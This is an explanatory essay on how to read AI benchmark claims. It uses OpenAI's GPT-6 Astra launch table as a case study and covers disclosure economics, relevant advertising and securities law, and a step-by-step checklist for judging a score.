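Confidentiality can also hide the facts readers need most. The agreement between OpenAI and Epoch AI over FrontierMath kept OpenAI's funding secret until after OpenAI had announced o3's score. An audit agreement should therefore let the auditor disclose who paid, what it examined and what it couldn't check, and should require it to publish unfavourable results. Without that requirement, a company could commission several audits and release only the most favourable one, which is misleading in the same way as reporting only the best of several attempts.

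A developer can reasonably disclose prompts, source code and the logs of hidden tasks only in confidence, but confidentiality isn't a good reason to withhold the token budget, the number of attempts, the number of tuned versions or the name of the task set. Those facts reveal little about how the system works, and buyers need them to compare scores, even if an auditor has confirmed the scores.

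## What missing information does to a marketing claim

Most people first see a benchmark score in a launch announcement, which supplies only some of the items on the report form. OpenAI's September 2026 post about GPT-6 Astra shows how a reader can misread a score even when a company discloses a lot.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI gave Astra's results in 40 table rows with 17 footnotes, some of them very helpful. In one, OpenAI printed the extra instructions Astra received on the coding benchmark FrontierCode and stated that it hadn't optimised them for the test. In another, it explained that it ran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional itself, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. The tables also include benchmarks on which Astra lost, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

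OpenAI notes below the tables that scores are "the maximum at any effort". Each score therefore comes from the best of several settings, but readers can't tell which setting that was on each benchmark or how the others scored. For most rows, the tables also omit the number of runs, the error bars and the token limit.

On ARC-AGI-3, outsiders can fill in some of the missing information because ARC Prize published the scores for every effort level. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch listed 98.6%, Astra's score at maximum effort. OpenAI probably replaced it with the 99.9% from high effort. The difference is only 1.3 points, but nobody can check for the same thing on benchmarks where OpenAI published only the best score.

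### One row, two harnesses

The ARC-AGI-3 row lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote to Astra's score says OpenAI used its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance". It doesn't mention that Sol's score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%.

In OpenAI's July test, the same two settings raised Sol's score on the public games by 25 points, or a factor of 2.9. Applying those two figures to Sol's 7.8% suggests it would score roughly 22% to 33% in the better harness.

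| Comparison | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's row, with different harnesses | 99.9% | 7.8% | 92 points |
| Both in the Standard harness | 62.7% | 7.8% | 55 points |
| Both in OpenAI's harness | 99.9% | 22–33% (estimate) | 67–77 points |

Astra is far ahead in all of these comparisons, but the published row exaggerates its lead by between 15 and 37 points. Intenex, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, called the row "extremely misleading" and quoted OpenAI's post as estimating about 30% for Sol in the new harness. The post contained no such estimate on 5 September. OpenAI may have removed it, or the commenter may have read it somewhere else.

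The mismatched pair of scores spread widely. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage repeated both figures without mentioning the harness. But it also argues that OpenAI isn't hiding anything, because the harness relies on documented features that any developer can use. That is a good defence of Astra's 99.9%, but it doesn't justify putting that score next to 7.8%, since a reader would also need to know about Sol's harness.

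François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, had anticipated this problem in July. The Decoder quotes him as saying that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but that this is acceptable if companies clearly report the settings and the cost. OpenAI's row lists the settings for only one of its three models and doesn't list any costs.

TNW also reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the start of the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize declined to do so because its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. Even a complete description of the harness would not make the score sufficient evidence for OpenAI's claim.

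### The figures that changed

OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, then withdrew it and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini found the changes by comparing archived copies. The last column below gives the figures in the post on 5 September.

| Figure | First version | Changed to | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
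| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (June–August) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

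OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimates. It blamed the withdrawal on a software bug and then on an internet outage. Later it said it couldn't disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

Noise could account for the mathematics scores. The revised Tier 4 has 41 problems, so each is worth 2.4 points. Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% amounts to four problems, and Sol's to one. Two honest runs could easily differ by that much. But noise doesn't explain why OpenAI switched from one result to another and back.

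The hallucination rate is harder to judge. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that Astra's system card (the technical report published with a model) doesn't give the number of test items for this benchmark. They suspect "benchmaxxing", in which a company reruns tests under different conditions to get better numbers. OpenAI also gave two different reasons for distrusting a Sol score on ExploitBench. It told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level customers can't buy. In the post's footnote, it blames the 5.5% on a turn limit that customers wouldn't face.

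Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, isn't surprised by late changes, because the model version, harness and grading often keep changing until the last days before a launch. TNW thinks the changes mostly favoured Astra. The most striking ones on the first afternoon did, but OpenAI had reversed them by 5 September. The lasting changes in the table raised Astra's score by 0.2 points and the scores of Anthropic's models by 1.5 and 1.9. This looks more like a rushed launch than a plan to inflate Astra's scores, though with a short list of changes readers wouldn't have had to guess. Chen wants companies to publish such a list whenever they revise a score.

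A company's reported score for a rival model can also conflict with other companies' figures. Marie noticed that Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 on AutomationBench, while Meta reported 50.3%. OpenAI's table also gives 26.9%. Someone who reads only one of these announcements has no reason to suspect a conflict. Early reactions may not help either. Marcus (2026) complains in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, got an advance look at that model.

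### Why silence should be bad news

When an announcement leaves something out, a reader can ignore the gap or assume the worst. The classic economic argument for assuming the worst comes from two papers of 1981. Sanford Grossman's was about warranties and product quality. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, used essentially the same proof for a salesman who knows more than the buyer. The argument needs six premises:

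1. The seller has the relevant facts.
2. The seller can be vague or silent but can't lie, because the buyer can check or the law forbids it.
3. Disclosure is free.
4. The seller always wants the buyer to think more highly of the product, and both agree on which facts are favourable.
5. The buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back.
6. The buyer takes the seller's motives into account.

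Suppose products range in quality from 1 to 5, with each level equally common, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by disclosing their quality. Once they do, the silent products average only 2, so sellers with a 3 disclose too. The average falls to 1.5, which makes disclosure worthwhile for sellers with a 2. Only sellers with a 1 gain nothing by disclosing, so buyers can treat silence as a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

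Milgrom's general proof is short. Let θ be the product's quality, x what the seller knows and r(x) what the seller reports. The seller could always reveal x in full, so any other report must leave the buyer at least as optimistic:

E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x]

Averaged over everything the seller might know, both sides equal E[θ], the buyer's expectation before hearing anything. If the left side were larger in some cases, it would have to be smaller in others, which the inequality rules out. The two sides must therefore be equal, so the seller hides nothing that matters to the buyer.

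Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N facts. The seller then reports the k most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Launch posts fit this model well. If a company has run 20 comparable benchmarks and announces its five best results, readers should expect the other 15 to be no better than the worst of those five.

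### Why readers react too little

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory. One player, the sender, learned a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so unravelling stopped short of full disclosure. Many receivers guessed too high when a number was withheld because they believed the hidden numbers were better than they were. Their guesses matched their stated beliefs, so they weren't simply careless. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more. Withholding a low number was therefore a sensible strategy.

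Without repeated feedback, many receivers remained too trusting. People who read benchmark claims get very little such feedback. A company may find, some months after buying an agent, that the agent performs worse than advertised, but the company will rarely learn whether the cause was hidden tuning, a smaller token budget or simply different tasks. A column on VoxEU suggests that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

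Assuming the worst about every missing item would also be a mistake, because several of Milgrom's other premises fail for benchmark claims:

- **The company may not know.** A team that never tested on held-out tasks has no held-out score to hide. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling can fail when the audience doesn't know whether the speaker has the facts. Milgrom saw this limit too, since the original proof assumes that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
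- **Outsiders can't check some statements.** Anyone can confirm that a benchmark has 89 tasks. Almost nobody outside the company can confirm that its engineers never looked at them, so the assurance is easy to give falsely.
- **Disclosure has a cost.** Prompts may be trade secrets, and a control run may cost thousands of dollars.
- **Good and bad news can be hard to tell apart.** A high token budget makes a score less impressive but may show more of what the system can do.
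- **Readers may not notice the gap.** Someone who has never heard of decomposition depth won't wonder why an announcement doesn't mention it.

A reader can ask the company how many versions it tuned. If the company declines to say, that is stronger evidence than the number's absence from a launch post, because the company might have forgotten to include it there.

### How much to discount a silent claim

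An invented example shows how large the discount might be. Suppose that half of all companies keep their final test tasks out of tuning, which makes their tuning clean. Of these, 80% say so in the announcement. Of the other companies, 10% give the same assurance falsely or by mistake. Out of 100 companies:

| | Gives the assurance | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tuning | 40 | 10 | 50 |
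| Tuned on the test tasks | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Only 10 of the 55 silent companies have clean tuning, or 18%. Suppose also that a claimed score of 80% means the agent will solve 79% of new tasks if the tuning was clean and 70% if it wasn't. After silence, a reader should expect

0.18 × 79% + 0.82 × 70% ≈ 72%

A reader who ignored the silence would expect a score of 74.5%, and one who assumed the worst would expect 70%. A reader given the assurance would put the chance of clean tuning at 40 in 45, or 89%, and expect a score of 78%.

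The discount can change a buyer's decision. Suppose a rival claims 75%, gives the assurance, and would lose the same 1 or 10 points on new tasks. Its expected score is 73%, slightly higher than that of the company that claims 80% without the assurance.

The result depends heavily on how common disclosure is among companies with nothing to hide:

| Clean companies that say so | Chance of clean tuning after silence | Expected score for a silent 80% claim |
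|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 74.2% |
| 50% | 36% | 73.2% |
| 80% | 18% | 71.6% |
| 99% | 1% | 70.1% |

In the first row, a company's silence about tuning is almost no evidence of bad tuning, because careful companies are silent too. Judging by the audits in the previous section, agent benchmarks are probably closer to that row than to the last one. Readers today should therefore discount a claim that leaves out tuning mainly because bad tuning is common, not because this company left it out. If a reporting standard became widespread, silence would count much more heavily against a claim, and companies with clean tuning would have more reason to disclose it.

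All of these percentages are invented. Nobody has measured how often companies tune on their test tasks or how often their assurances are true.

### Omissions push in different directions

Some omissions hide the fact that a score is too low, and others don't affect the score at all, so subtracting a few points for every missing item would be wrong.

| Missing item | Likely effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
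| Tuning on the test tasks | Inflates the score | The best of 20 equally good versions can score 7 to 10 points too high on 89 tasks |
| Prior access to the tasks or answers | Inflates the score | AVO's builders could study the 25 games on which it scored 100% |
| Choice among runs or settings | Inflates the score | Astra's best effort level on ARC-AGI-3 beat maximum effort by 1.3 points |
| A low token budget or poor harness | Understates ability | Two settings raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% |
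| A rival's test conditions | Can exaggerate the lead | Astra's 92-point lead over Sol |
| Number of runs and error bars | Could go either way | Fable 5.1's mathematics score moved by four problems |
| Cost | Leaves the score intact but its usefulness unknown | Astra matched Sol on one index at a higher price |

In Artificial Analysis tests reported by TNW, Astra and Sol both scored 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, but Astra cost 75% more per task at maximum effort. Even if both scores are accurate, a customer whose work resembles that index would be wasting money on Astra.

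A company whose agent scored well on a small token budget would normally advertise the fact, so an unstated budget suggests a large one. The incentive is reversed when a company reports a rival's score, because a low budget makes the rival look worse. Unstated low budgets are therefore most likely in the scores that companies report for rivals, and in tests by outside groups that can't afford more.

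The best remedy is to publish scores at two computing budgets together. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the o3 model scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Customers who saw only the higher score would have had no idea what performance they could afford, while the lower score alone would have understated what o3 could do.

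### What the law requires

US advertising law puts the burden of proof on the advertiser. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Under the FTC's 1984 policy statement on the subject, a company that advertises a particular level of evidence for a claim, such as test results, must have that evidence.

The FTC applied this rule to an AI accuracy figure in 2025. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado said it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained only to classify academic writing. The settlement bars Workado from making claims about the tool's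 effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that a company tuned on one kind of task and advertised for another.

Texas went further towards requiring disclosure. Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed either to define any such metric in its marketing and explain how it calculated the figure, or to hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. These terms bind only Pieces, but they are close to what a buyer of any agent would want.

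Competitors can also sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising. A company that challenges a rival's "tests prove" claim can win by showing that the tests don't prove it. Castrol beat Quaker State this way in a 1992 case about motor oil, without having to show that its own oil was better. A company that says a benchmark proves its agent is better than a rival's takes a similar risk if the two agents ran under different conditions.

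Securities law protects investors rather than customers, and it treats silence more leniently. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under the main antifraud rule on misleading statements. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A company that publishes a benchmark score and conceals that it came from the best of 200 versions is therefore more exposed to such a suit than one that publishes no scores.

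In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission settled with Presto Automation over exaggerated AI claims. The company had told investors that its drive-through ordering system eliminated the need for human order-taking, but most orders needed human help. An agent's benchmark score would be just as misleading if people had finished some of the tasks and the report didn't say so. Rules against misleading investors may soon matter more for benchmark claims, since OpenAI may go public in 2027, according to Forlini.

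It is unclear how a court would judge something like Astra's ARC-AGI-3 row. OpenAI did disclose Astra's harness, and the model leads by a wide margin even in a fair comparison. But the FTC has long warned that accurate fine print may not correct a misleading headline. Legal action usually comes long after customers have chosen a product. The AI companies in these cases also settled, so courts never ruled on their claims. A buyer therefore can't treat the absence of a lawsuit as evidence that a score is sound.

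### How to read a claim

Before discounting a claim, a reader can look for the missing details in the footnotes, the system card and the benchmark's leaderboard, and ask the company for anything still missing. The items below are meant to be checked in order. The early ones determine whether the score is evidence of performance on new tasks, and the later ones whether it supports a comparison or a purchase. If an item is missing, the narrower statement on the right replaces the company's claim.

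| Step | What to check | What you can still say if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact task set, and who had seen the tasks | The system scored this much on tasks its builders or model may have known |
| 2 | How many versions the team tuned, and on which tasks | One version reached this score at least once; expect less on new tasks |
| 3 | Attempts per task and the rule for choosing an answer | The system reached this score with an unknown number of tries; a single try may do worse |
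| 4 | Number of runs, error bars and grader version | This was the measured result; a small lead over a rival may be chance |
| 5 | Harness and decomposition depth | The whole system earned the score; how much the model or the teamwork contributed is unknown |
| 6 | The rival's harness, budget, effort and tuning | Each system got its score in its own test; which one is better is unknown |
| 7 | Token budget | The system can reach this score with some budget; yours may give a different result |
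| 8 | Cost and time per task | The system can do this share of the tasks; whether it is worth buying is unknown |
| 9 | Whether the tested version is the one on sale | A version of the product earned this score |

Even a well-documented score may come from a different version of the model than the one released. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was not the version ARC Prize had tested in December 2024.

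A reader can stop as soon as the narrower statement no longer supports their decision. A researcher who wants to know whether any system can solve these tasks may not care about cost, while a buyer choosing between two products can stop at step 6 if the rival's conditions are missing.

For the Astra row, ARC Prize's results supply most of the missing information, but the claimed 92-point lead over Sol fails at step 6. The claim that remains supported is that Astra beat Sol by 62.7% to 7.8% in the same minimal harness, and that both would probably score higher in OpenAI's own harness.
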